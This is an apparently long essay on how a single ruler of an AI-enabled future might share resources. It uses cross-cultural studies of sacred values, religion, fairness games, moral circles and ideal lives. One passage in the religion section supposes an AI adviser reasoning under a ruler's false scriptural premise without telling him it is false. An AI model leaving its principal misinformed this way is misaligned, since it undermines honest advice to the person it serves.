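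Each participant judged one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In one experiment, the basic version required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, instead of money, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

The money made settlers who weren't absolutists less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more willing to support violence against it. The pattern was the same among Palestinians offered money for concessions on Jerusalem or for recognising Israel.

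Absolutists became less hostile when the other side gave up something sacred of its own. The odds that a Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response fell by three quarters. Participants didn't become more confident that the deal would work, so the concessions seem to have mattered for their own sake.

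This result complicates Forethought's case for having many powerholders, which relies on them buying and selling distant galaxies. An owner who considers what happens there sacred might find an offer insulting, and a higher offer more insulting. A symbolic concession of little material value could work better, if the buyer had something sacred to give up.

Some researchers think that many such values are only "pseudosacred" and that people compromise once refusing would hurt them enough. The experiment can't rule this out, since nobody had to live with the consequences of refusing a deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* later asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about parts of possible agreements, and estimated that both groups preferred 55 of 256 deals to the status quo. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a group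 can prefer a deal on the whole even if many of its members would fight it.

### Rival faiths

Forethought imagines two believers, Annie and Bob, who worship different gods. Annie could probably strike a good bargain with someone who cares mainly about nature, for instance by worshipping on planets whose forests she leaves wild. She and Bob have no such compromise. Forethought compares their situation to the "narcissism of small differences", in which people quarrel most bitterly with those who most resemble them.

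If Bob decided the future, Annie's loss would depend on what she thinks of his worship. If she considers it half as good as her own, a universe full of it gives her half of what she wanted. If she considers it worthless, she gets nothing, and if she considers it idolatry, she would prefer an empty universe. Real believers hold all three attitudes toward other faiths.

Religious disagreements are also partly about facts, such as whether a god exists and what he commands. Habryka or Herd could therefore expect a well-informed ruler to give up any false beliefs and the demands that rest on them. But Forethought points out that people may want advice only within limits, just as politicians choose advisers who share their general outlook. A ruler could tell his AI to work out the best future on the assumption that his scripture is true. The AI could do this honestly, and he might never learn that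 the assumption was false.

No religion is close to including most of humanity. Pew Research Center (2025) put Christians at 28.8% of the world's population in 2020. According to Business Today's *Islam to be world's largest religion by 2035, Christianity surges in Africa*, *The Future of World Religions* (Hackett, Diamant and colleagues, 2026) projects that Muslims will grow from 25.6% of the population to 35.8% by 2070, while Christians stay at about 29%. People with no religion would fall from 24.2% to 17%. With these shares, the chance that two random people belong to the same broad group rises only from about 23% to 26%.

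Births drive most of the change. Muslim women have 3.1 children on average, compared with about two for other women, and the unaffiliated are concentrated in China, whose population is shrinking. According to The Christian Century's *Muslims projected to become world's largest faith group by 2035, Pew says*, the projections assume that people will keep changing religion and migrating at steady rates. That assumption may not hold for fifty years.

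A sole ruler's religion would also depend on where he came from. A ruler from China would probably have none, since 1.28 billion people there were religiously unaffiliated in 2020. In the United States, the unaffiliated share of the population is projected to reach 41% by 2070, according to Texas Public Radio's *Muslims will outnumber Christians worldwide by 2035, report says* (2026). The world may become more religious while the countries most likely to produce a sole ruler become less so.

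### Would believers let others live differently?

Most believers already live beside people whose faith or conduct they disapprove of, which is the best reply to the fear that a religious ruler would impose his way of life on everyone. Despite the disagreements about sex and family in the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the United States was the only one where more people called their compatriots' morals bad than good. This is weak evidence of tolerance, because many respondents were probably thinking of people much like themselves.

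The study of possible peace deals offers more direct evidence, because both Israelis and Palestinians favoured unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone, even though they had fought over some of those sites. But participants were comparing deals with the status quo, not with a future in which their own side could dictate the terms. Someone may support open access because he believes in it, or because he expects any attempt at exclusive control to lead to more violence.

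History suggests that the second reason matters. Forethought cites the long record of religious conversion by conquest as one of several cases in which the powerful changed what others believed. University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes a review in which Atran and Ginges conclude that religion increases trust within groups but may increase conflict between them. But some believers think that forced worship is worthless. A ruler who agreed would have a religious reason to leave people free, even if nobody could resist him.

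To distinguish the two kinds of tolerance, a survey would have to ask people what they would allow if their own group held all the power. The answers would matter even for people who want very little from the future, because a ruler who thought he had a duty to prevent sin might refuse them even a single galaxy, however little he would lose by giving it to them.

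## What people count as a fair division

A ruler who did not object to how other people live would still have to decide how much to leave them. Economic games offer some evidence on how people make such decisions.

Suppose the first player has 10 coins and offers a stranger 3. In the dictator game the stranger has no say, but in the ultimatum game she can refuse, and if she does, both players get nothing. If she cared only about money, she would accept a single coin. A first player who expected this and also cared only about money would offer no more than that.

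The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker. The first player divides the 10 coins as he likes, but the onlooker has 5 coins of her own and can spend 1 to reduce his total by 3. If he gives away only 1 coin and she punishes him, he ends up with 6, the stranger with 1 and the onlooker with 4. If she punishes him despite gaining nothing, she is willing to pay to enforce a standard of fairness. A ruler with secure power could divide resources without facing refusal or punishment.

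### Fifteen small-scale societies

For a long time, nearly all the players were university students. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of field researchers took the games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* reports that pure self-interest did not explain behaviour in any of them, and that the groups differed far more than earlier research had suggested.

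*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that the average offer in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga families work largely on their own, and they almost never refused an offer, however low. Lamalera crews hunt together in large boats and divide each whale by detailed rules, so they are used to sharing something nobody could have caught alone.

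In ultimatum games among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players offered more than half, and others often refused. People there who accept a large gift become indebted to the giver and can lose standing. Economists usually interpret a refusal as punishment for meanness, but that can't explain why someone would turn down 60%. Some people might likewise resent a ruler's gifts, however generous.

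Offers were higher in groups that traded more in markets and had more to gain from working together. The players' individual characteristics explained little.

Henrich's team later ran all three games in 15 populations, including some from the first round. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), they reported that people in every population were more willing to pay to punish a division the more unequal it was, though some populations punished much more than others. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game, where nobody could punish them. People who grow up where others punish meanness may learn to be generous even when they could get away with being mean. A ruler might keep such a habit for years after he stopped needing it, but the games can't show whether he would keep it for centuries.

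*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) used the same games to test where these standards come from. The team measured market exchange as the share of calories people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers, and people in larger communities punished unfairness more. Followers of Islam or Christianity also made fairer offers, but not in every game. Someone who bought all their food and followed one of these religions would be expected to offer roughly 20 percentage points more in the dictator and ultimatum games than someone who bought none and followed neither religion.

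These are correlations across a small number of populations, and the causation may run the other way, with fair-minded groups finding it easier to trade. But if the team is right, generosity towards strangers depends a good deal on institutions through which people learned to deal with them. In that case, Yudkowsky's argument that people share the same basic emotions would be little help in predicting how much a ruler would give away.

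### What the games leave out

Players may not see the game as the researcher does. The Orma of Kenya played a related game in which each person could contribute to a common pot. They recognised it as *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as a school, and gave accordingly. Henrich's team thinks that people bring the rules of everyday life into the game, and that this partly explains how they play. But a ruler dividing galaxies might find no familiar custom that fits, or might choose whichever one suits him.

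Laboratory results count against Herd's claim that few people give exactly nothing to strangers. In a 2011 review of dictator games, Christoph Engel found that players gave away 28% on average and that more than a third gave nothing, although students were more selfish than other adults. John List showed in 2007 that far fewer players gave anything when they could also take money from the other person, as a sole ruler always could.

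People also seem to give more when they know they are being studied. In a 2013 study by Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer, a man gave strangers at a Las Vegas bus stop $20 each in casino chips and suggested that they could share them with somebody standing nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any, while those who knew about it often did. Perhaps people don't think of an ordinary gift as something to divide, but a ruler who controlled whole galaxies might not think of them that way either.

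Larger sums have more effect on refusals than on offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees in villages in northeast India. At 20,000 rupees, almost nobody refused even a low offer. A 2019 review by Andrew Larney and colleagues found that larger sums hardly changed offers in ultimatum games but slightly reduced the share people gave away in dictator games.

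Some of Henrich's original samples were small, with about 20 pairs of players each among the Machiguenga and in Lamalera. Procedures also differed between sites. For example, people in Lamalera played for cigarettes instead of money. The researchers had ranked the societies by market exchange using their own judgment. The later studies used the same procedures at every site and measured market exchange by what people bought, and the link between markets and fairness remained.

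A more basic criticism is that one village may not represent a whole culture. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) studied 16 villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, and found that the villages differed in cooperation about as much as whole societies had in earlier research. They attributed this partly to differences in the villages' size and social connections. Some of the differences between Henrich's societies may therefore be differences between villages. Henrich and colleagues replied in a letter titled *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*. The dispute matters less for a one-actor future than for anthropology, because both sides agree that people's circumstances affect how generously they play.

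### Luck and merit in sixty countries

Someone who splits a sum equally with a stranger may believe in equality, or may see no reason why either deserves more. To tell these motives apart, researchers need to vary how the money was earned, and it helps if the person dividing it can't keep any.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind with about 65,000 people in 60 countries, which hold 80% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup recruited representative samples in 2018. Each participant decided how to pay two real workers, one of whom had initially received $6 (adjusted for local prices) and the other nothing. Participants could keep this division, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

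Some participants learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others learned that the winner had been more productive. A third group also learned that a lottery had picked the winner, but half of any money they moved would be lost, so an equal split left each worker with $2. The researchers measured inequality as the gap between the two payments divided by their total. This measure is 1 if one worker gets everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split.

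*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports that average inequality was 0.366 after a lottery and 0.678 when the winner had performed better, an increase of 85%. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that making redistribution wasteful raised inequality by only 14%. Most people apparently care much more about whether a gap is deserved than about how much is lost in closing it. A typical participant in this experiment might accept the loss of half the galaxies for the sake of fairness, though someone with linear values would consider it a disaster.

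The researchers distinguish three ideals. Egalitarians consider any gap unfair, meritocrats accept a gap due to performance but not one due to luck, and libertarians accept both if the procedure was fair. Each participant made only one decision, which isn't enough to identify their ideal. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) explains how to estimate the share of people who hold each ideal by comparing groups. People who split the money equally even when one worker performed better count as egalitarians, and people who accept a gap after a lottery count as libertarians. The share of meritocrats is the proportion who accept a gap due to performance minus the proportion who accept one due to luck. This assumes that nobody accepts a gap due to luck but rejects one due to performance.

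Worldwide, 37% of people are meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Rutar also reports that Canada has the highest share of meritocrats (70%), followed by Australia (68%) and Italy (65%), while China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%) have the highest shares of libertarians. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) conclude in a later version of *Fairness Across the World* that countries disagree mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair.

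These results don't always match a country's reputation. People in China, which is governed by a communist party, accept more inequality due to luck than people in any other country in the global study. In an earlier experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations, because America had more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats.

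Some of the gap between China and Norway seems to begin in childhood. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* describes a follow-up study in which adults in both countries could redistribute rewards between children. When the children were five, Norwegian adults accepted almost no inequality due to luck, while Chinese adults accepted almost as much as they did between adults. This shows which rules children grow up under, but not whether they would still endorse those rules after long reflection.

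Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, also points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything happens for a reason. A participant who thinks the lottery winner was meant to win may have a different belief about the world rather than a different ideal of fairness. Others may have thought it wasn't their place to take money from a stranger.

### Differences within countries

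Most of the disagreement about fairness is probably within countries. If the national shares of meritocrats were spread evenly from 5% to Canada's 70%, the average would be close to the reported 37%, and differences between countries would account for about 15% of the variance. This is a rough estimate, because the true spread could be wider or narrower.

Some pairs of countries still differ a lot. The reported shares imply that two random Canadians have at least a 53% chance of holding the same ideal, while a Canadian and a Chinese person have at most a 42% chance. For two random people from anywhere in the world, the chance is about 35%.

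The Global Preference Survey gives a similar picture of generosity. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure altruism, they asked how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received the equivalent of 1,000 euros. They also asked how people return favours and whether they would punish unfair treatment even at some loss to themselves.

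Differences between countries account for about 12% of the variation in altruism, 12% in returning favours, and 7% in punishing unfairness. Two people from different countries would therefore typically differ in altruism only about 7% more than two people from the same country. The researchers chose questions whose answers had matched people's behaviour with real money, but they tested this on German students. The donation in the altruism question was hypothetical, and donors choose which good cause to support, so a generous answer may reflect concern for a person's own group more than for strangers.

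Knowing the decider's sex, income or education wouldn't help much either. In the 2020 version of the sixty-country study, each was associated with a difference of less than 0.02 on the inequality scale. But people on their way to power may differ from the public in ways these categories miss. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with MBA students at an Ivy League university and found that the students left much more inequality in place than the average American, whether it came from luck or merit. The students were also far more sensitive to waste. About 10% were egalitarians, 23% were libertarians and 23% were meritocrats, but 44% fitted none of these three ideals. Many in this last group allowed more inequality for performance than for luck but didn't fully correct for luck.

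Technology founders may or may not resemble these students. If they do, a sample of ordinary citizens would overstate how equally a founder who made the decision would share.

### A surplus that nobody earned

Applying these ideals to a future decided by one actor requires inference. The experiments involved dividing a few dollars between two workers, and nobody has tested whether people would apply the same standards to dividing galaxies among billions of people.

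Almås and colleagues (2022) think all three ideals recommend equal shares of money that nobody has earned, which economists call "manna from heaven". The galaxies are similar in that nobody made them, but somebody will probably own the means of reaching them, and then the ideals recommend different divisions.

| Decider's ideal | Nobody owns the surplus yet | The owner was lucky | The owner performed best |
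|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal shares | Equal shares | Equal shares |
| Meritocratic | Equal shares | Equal shares | More for the owner |
| Libertarian | Equal shares | Owner keeps it | Owner keeps it |

A person picked at random from the world's population, with no stake in the surplus, would have about a 64% chance of dividing it equally if they thought the owner had been lucky, but a 27% chance if they thought the owner had earned it. A libertarian would also need to believe that the owner had acquired it fairly before agreeing that the owner had a right to keep it. By that standard, a ruler who seized power in a coup would have no right to keep anything.

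An egalitarian who divided the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among today's 8 billion people would give each of them 2.5. Someone for whom *n* galaxies are worth *n*/(*n* + 1) of everything he could want, as in the earlier example, would get 71% of his best outcome. The eight billion owners could also trade, so a single egalitarian decider might create the conditions that Forethought thinks a near-best future needs. But equal shares wouldn't be enough if the decider forbade uses he disapproved of. He would also have to decide whether future people, animals and digital minds each get a share.

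A meritocrat has to decide what counts as performance. In the formula Almås and colleagues use for two people, each person's fair share is the amount he produced divided by the total the two produced. Nobody produced the galaxies, so if they count as the product, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. If the product is instead the AI that makes the galaxies reachable, a few engineers might deserve nearly all of the galaxies.

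Suppose a meritocratic ruler decides that the 1,000 people who built this AI earned 99% of the galaxies. Each of them gets about 20 million. Everyone else shares the remaining 200 million, a fortieth of a galaxy each, and the person in the example gets about 2% of his best outcome instead of 71%. If the 1,000 owners also have similar values, trade among them would probably do little for anyone whose ideal they don't share.

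Such a ruler needn't think the builders were far better than their rivals. *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (NHH, 2026) reports two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. Participants widely accepted extreme inequality, even when the winner had only slightly outperformed the runner-up. On this view, a company that finished its AI a month ahead of a competitor might have a claim to almost everything.

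Another meritocrat could choose equal shares on the same facts, because the builders depended on earlier scientists, rich investors and good timing. Cappelen and Tungodden similarly argue that people can agree that rewards should follow effort and achievement and still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept (cited in Folkestad, 2026, *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*). People worldwide tend to believe that luck plays a larger part than merit in existing inequality, which would favour equal shares. But people also tend to hold beliefs that justify their own position, and a ruler who had won control of the galaxies would have a strong motive to think he had earned them. Habryka and Herd could answer that an honest AI adviser would correct his mistakes about who did what. But the adviser couldn't settle how much a person deserves for inborn talent, since that isn't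 simply a question of fact.

The ruler also has a stake in the division, unlike the participants who paid the workers. Almås and colleagues give a simple model of how someone weighs fairness against his own gain. If nothing is lost in sharing, he values keeping *y* out of a total *X* at

*y* − *β*(*y* − *m*)²/(2*X*)

where *m* is the amount he thinks he fairly deserves and *β* is how much he cares about fairness. This is highest when *y* = *m* + *X*/*β*, or at *y* = *X* if that amount exceeds the total. If he considers half fair and his *β* is 5, he keeps 70% of the money in a dictator game and gives away 30%.

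If the same man divides the galaxies among eight billion people and thinks everyone deserves an equal share, his own fair share is close to zero. According to the formula, he then keeps about 20% and leaves two galaxies for each other person, so the person in the example still gets 67% of his best outcome. If he instead treats the rest of humanity as one other player, he keeps 70% and everyone else gets three quarters of a galaxy each, which gives the person in the example 43% of his best outcome. This second possibility is plausible, because Heiner Schumacher and colleagues (2017) found that many people who could gain at others' expense paid little attention to how many others would lose.

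More than a third of players give nothing in a dictator game, and they are harder to judge. In the model, anyone who considers half fair and has a *β* of 2 or less keeps all the money, so a man with a *β* of 1 and a man with a *β* of 2 would behave identically in the laboratory. But with eight billion people to share with, the man with a *β* of 1 would keep all the galaxies, while the man with a *β* of 2 would keep half and leave the person in the example with 56% of his best outcome.

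## Who counts morally: strangers, animals, future people and machines

In the sixty-country fairness experiment, participants divided money between two workers, and nobody doubted that both mattered. A ruler would also have to decide who matters. The *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally. Someone who includes many beings of one kind, such as strangers, may include few of another, such as animals.

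### Strangers

The best evidence on strangers comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025). In 2020 and 2021, Gallup interviewed about 64,000 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Each respondent imagined dividing $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. Two of the questions paired a random stranger from the respondent's country with somebody closer, such as a relative, a neighbour or a person of the same religion. Another paired a random compatriot with a random person from anywhere in the world. *Moral universalism* here means giving strangers the same weight as people one is close to, so a full universalist always splits the money equally.

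The money was imaginary, and respondents couldn't keep any of it even in the story. Someone who never shares their own money could therefore score as fully universalist, because the questions measure whom people favour, not how much they would give up.

On average, people gave 37% to the more distant person. About a quarter split the money equally every time, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person. National averages ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Richer countries were not more universalist. University graduates were more universalist than other people in the West, but less so in poorer countries. Only 8.4% of the variation was between countries, so two people from different countries typically differ about 5% more than two people from the same country.

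In the researchers' model, each further dollar a person receives matters less than the last, so the split shows how much weight the respondent gives each recipient. The average split of 37 to 63 implies that the stranger counts 59% as much as the closer person. The figure is about 35% for China and 85% for Ethiopia. A ruler might instead think that each further galaxy does his compatriots as much good as the last. If he counted a foreigner at 59% of a compatriot, he would best satisfy his own values by giving foreigners nothing, even though the same weighting implies a 37 to 63 split in the survey.

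Better reflection might not remove the preference, because many people who favour their own group apparently think they ought to. The researchers asked half of the respondents what they would do and the other half what would be morally right, and the average answers differed by less than one percentage point.

How fairly people treat strangers at home also only weakly predicts how fairly they treat foreigners. People in East Asia and the Middle East were relatively even-handed among compatriots, while Western Europeans were relatively even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. Across individuals, the two measures correlated at only 0.32. If both followed bell curves, about 30% of people would be above average on both, compared with 25% if the measures were unrelated. The true link may be stronger, because each measure uses only one or two answers.

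### Animals

The psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale in 2016 to measure concern for other species as well as for people. Respondents see a set of concentric circles and place 30 beings and things in them, including relatives, members of other groups, villains, animals and plants. Anything in the inner circle scores 3, the outer circle 2, the fringes 1 and the area outside 0, so totals run from 0 to 90. Respondents can put everything in the inner circle, and they don't have to do anything for what they put there.

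In *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the scale to about 6,700 students at 41 universities. The average total was 46, and differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The universities were mostly in richer countries, and their students probably resemble each other more than whole populations do. Students who trusted other people more had slightly wider moral circles, though the study can't show which causes which.

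The total also doesn't show who is in the circle. Suppose one person puts relatives, members of his own group, people he reveres and all the animals in the inner circle, and everything else outside. Another puts all the humans except villains in the inner circle, and leaves out villains, animals, plants and the environment. Both have put 15 of the scale's 30 items in the inner circle, so both score 45. Kirkland and colleagues cite evidence that some people do value animals and ecosystems above human outsiders, while others do the opposite.

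It would be risky to infer from a ruler's kindness to animals that he would be kind to people of another faith. The Jains of India are a possible example of why. Their religion teaches non-violence towards all living things, and 92% of them called themselves vegetarian in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, but 54% said they wouldn't accept a Muslim as a neighbour. However, some people avoid meat to stay pure rather than to spare animals, and people who don't want a Muslim neighbour may still think that a Muslim's suffering matters.

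*Speciesism* means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Lucius Caviola and colleagues measured it in 2019 by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". More speciesist participants also tended to score higher on racism and sexism.

Adults may put humans first partly because they learned to. In experiments that Matti Wilks and colleagues published in 2021, almost all adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs, but children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human. If upbringing affects this much whom people care about, we can't use Yudkowsky's argument from shared biology to predict whom a ruler would care about.

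People also adjust their beliefs about animals' minds to suit their diet. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that meat eaters attributed less of a mind to animals they thought of as food, and even less when they expected to eat meat soon. A ruler whose wealth depended on the labour of digital minds would have a similar motive to doubt that they could suffer.

People often show less concern for animals when acting on it would cost them money. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, about half of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, although most Americans eat its products. When Swiss voters could impose such a ban in 2022, 63% rejected it. The Swiss had to consider how their votes would affect food prices and the survey respondents did not, though the two countries may also differ for other reasons.

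### Future people

Almost everyone says that future generations matter. Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) used data from more than 160,000 people in 35 countries and concluded that a sense of responsibility to future generations is widespread and mostly unrelated to age, sex and other demographic traits.

People agree less about what they owe future generations. In *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,619 people in seven countries to rate twelve principles from 0 to 6. Support for avoiding harm and ensuring humanity's survival was high in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Support for sharing wellbeing fairly between generations varied more and was especially low in Japan. A ruler might therefore feel obliged to leave a habitable world, but not to share the galaxies equally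 with everyone born later.

Rating a principle requires no sacrifice, but the researchers also asked which principles would justify tax rises or a ban on developing risky technology. Many of the people who said none would had rated the principles favourably, and they often mentioned the taxes or bans when explaining their answer. *How Much Do People Value Future Generations?* reports a similar gap in surveys from Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most respondents said they cared about future generations and would accept a lower standard of living for them, but not all of these people supported public action that might help.

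These surveys don't separate grandchildren from people born a thousand years from now. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) did so with 3,876 Americans. In one study, participants placed each of the next 50 generations, counted as 25 years each, in the circles of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. About four fifths of participants cared less about people the further in the future they would live, and on average they kept only the first seven generations, or 175 years, above the scale's fringes. The eighth scored 0.92, which the paper calls near zero, although it is almost a third of the maximum. In another study, participants had only 100 points of concern to distribute and gave more than half to people alive today.

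The remaining fifth of participants give roughly equal weight to the near and the distant future. They also tend to care more about distant strangers and the natural world. If they were all bodhisattvas in Forethought's sense, a ruler chosen at random from Americans would have about a one in five chance of being one. But they gave the fiftieth generation an average of only 1.22 out of 3, and answering required no sacrifice. A brief exercise in thinking about people across time extended the average participant's concern from about 250 years to 1,000, so these answers may not be very stable. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years might also care about later generations because he would meet them.

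Someone can care about everyone who will live and still see no reason to bring more people into existence. Participants in nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues (2022), however, thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They preferred populations with more total happiness, but also those with higher average happiness. Some would even add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. Participants gave more weight to total happiness when encouraged to reflect. This somewhat supports the idea that reflection makes people's values more linear, though preferring a bigger happy population to a smaller one doesn't commit anyone to filling galaxies.

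### Machines

Whether a machine matters morally depends partly on whether it can feel anything, which nobody knows how to establish. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that people attribute far less sentience, or capacity to feel, to AI systems than to living things. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that people are more open to the possibility of sentient AI in the abstract than in concrete cases, so they may be less generous to actual machines than their general opinions suggest.

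Even people who include machines may do so for different reasons. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public how much various capacities contribute to deserving moral consideration, which it defined as mattering for one's own sake, even if less than a human does. A quarter of the public said intelligence contributes a great deal, and about one in seven said it contributes nothing. Someone in the first group might protect a brilliant machine but dismiss a simple one that feels only bliss, while a hedonist might do the reverse.

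Evidence from outside the West is thin. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites older surveys in which only minorities in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand favoured legal rights for robots. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) covered 1,100 participants in ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Egypt, but it examined how humanlike a chatbot seems, not whether it matters morally.

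The choice of sample also affects the results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to a nationally representative American sample and to users of Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and found substantial differences between the two groups' answers. Law and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so their one-in-five figure may not hold for Americans in general.

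Hardly anyone who gave these answers has yet had to give something up for a machine's sake. People who sincerely favour protecting sentient AI may feel differently once protection means slower work or higher prices.

### If the decider leaves most minds out

A difference over who counts morally would reduce the value of the future more than most other differences in values. Suppose a future society has a fixed number of minds, 1 in 100 of them human and the rest digital. The ruler counts only humans and gives each of them the best possible life, worth one unit. Someone else believes a digital life can be worth just as much. The table shows how much value each of them thinks this future captures.

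| Life of each digital mind | By the ruler's ideal | By the ideal that counts every mind |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as it could be | 100% | about 50% |
| Neither good nor bad | 100% | 1% |
| Slightly bad (−0.1 units) | 100% | −9% |

In the last row, the second person would prefer extinction to a future that the ruler considers perfect. Suppose the ruler had instead given every digital mind the best possible life but left nine in ten humans with lives that were neither good nor bad. Under the ideal that counts every mind equally, that future would still capture 99% of the value, though the neglected humans would presumably value it less. When most minds are digital, the boundary between humans and machines matters far more under this ideal than the boundary between compatriots and foreigners.

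A ruler who counts digital minds could also cause a loss by other people's standards. If the ruler replaced everyone with digital minds, a person who thinks machines feel nothing would believe that no one was left.

Herd could reply, as he does about human subjects, that slight concern is enough when generosity requires little sacrifice. If treating the digital minds well took 1% of the reachable galaxies, a ruler with diminishing values like those in the earlier example would lose only about one part in two trillion of his ideal. He might agree just because a subject he liked had asked him.

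The reply fails if he has no concern for them and nobody he listens to speaks up for them. It can also fail if he has linear values, since slight concern won't outweigh losing 1% of the galaxies. Farm animals show how this can happen without malice. Cage-free eggs usually cost only a little more than eggs from caged hens, yet most of the world's laying hens still live in cages. Habryka is right that the cheapest meat might eventually come from tissue without a mind, but nobody knows whether the cheapest digital worker would also be mindless.

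Good treatment is also not enough for someone who wants many more minds to exist. A ruler who leaves the distant galaxies empty mistreats nobody, but by that person's standards he may lose nearly all the possible value. A ruler who cares only a little about digital minds could create vast numbers of them or none, depending on how much he values each one. Suppose the resources for one human life could support 1,000 digital lives, and he values each additional life as much as the last. If he values a digital life at a hundredth of a human one, the same resources produce ten times as much value when spent on digital lives, so he fills the galaxies with them. At a ten-thousandth, they produce only a tenth as much, and he creates none.

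As with most of the moral foundations, a random group from one country would contain most of the world's variety in views about who counts morally. If many people held power, someone who cared about digital minds could buy galaxies for them or pay other owners to treat their digital minds well. But trade doesn't help if the other owners think creating such minds is wrong and refuse to sell. It also lets owners who don't care about digital minds extort those who do.

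## What kind of life and future people want

A ruler could care about every mind and still give them lives that few people would choose. Most surveys of values measure how people judge behaviour or treat others, but a few researchers have asked what people would want for themselves if they faced no constraints.

### How much of a good thing

For *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, self-esteem and health on scales from 0 to 100. The happiness scale ran from nothing but sadness (0) to nothing but happiness (100). Participants also wrote down their ideal IQ and lifespan. The team ran the study twice using online panels, first with 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then with 5,650 people in 27.

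Most people chose answers well below the maximum, and the averages were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted unbroken happiness. A ruler who filled the universe with unbroken happiness would create a life that more than nine in ten of these participants did not choose for themselves.

The scales measure which level people prefer, but not how much worse another level would be for them. One person who chooses 75 for happiness may find 100 almost as good. Another may choose 75 because he wants to be able to grieve when a friend dies, and may think a person who can't grieve has lost something essential.

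Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate ideals in places shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, since these traditions tend to treat good and bad as inseparable and always changing. As predicted, the average across the five scales in the larger study was lower in China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (72) than in the other countries (78). The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' answers overlap by about 85%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that differences between the 27 countries account for around 8% of the variation in answers, about the same share as for how people divide money between strangers and those closer to them.

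Hornsey and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the result comes from people in some Asian countries simply avoiding the ends of a scale. The Philippines, which is mostly Christian, and Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim, had two of the four highest averages. The difference also appeared in the ages people wrote down, and that question had no scale.

The team then asked nine questions about an ideal society, covering topics such as freedom, morality, crime and technology. The two groups of countries hardly differed overall, but averages for individual countries ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines. A Japanese ruler might therefore want a calmer life for himself than a Brazilian ruler would, without wanting a very different society.

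Participants in the first study wanted an IQ of about 123 on average. Psychologists define IQ by comparison with other people and set the average at 100, so no ruler could give everyone an IQ of 123. Making everyone equally brilliant would please participants if they only wanted to understand more than they do now, but it would disappoint them if they wanted to be cleverer than their neighbours.

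*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in two sets of surveys, which asked almost 20,000 participants in total how satisfied with life an ideal or perfect person would be. In the set covering 49 countries, only about 15% chose the maximum. The ideal level of satisfaction was higher in richer, better educated and more individualistic countries. In Germany, 86% of participants thought the ideal was to be at least very happy, compared with 18.5% in Bhutan. A random German and a random Bhutanese participant would disagree about this 73% of the time, compared with 24% for two Germans.

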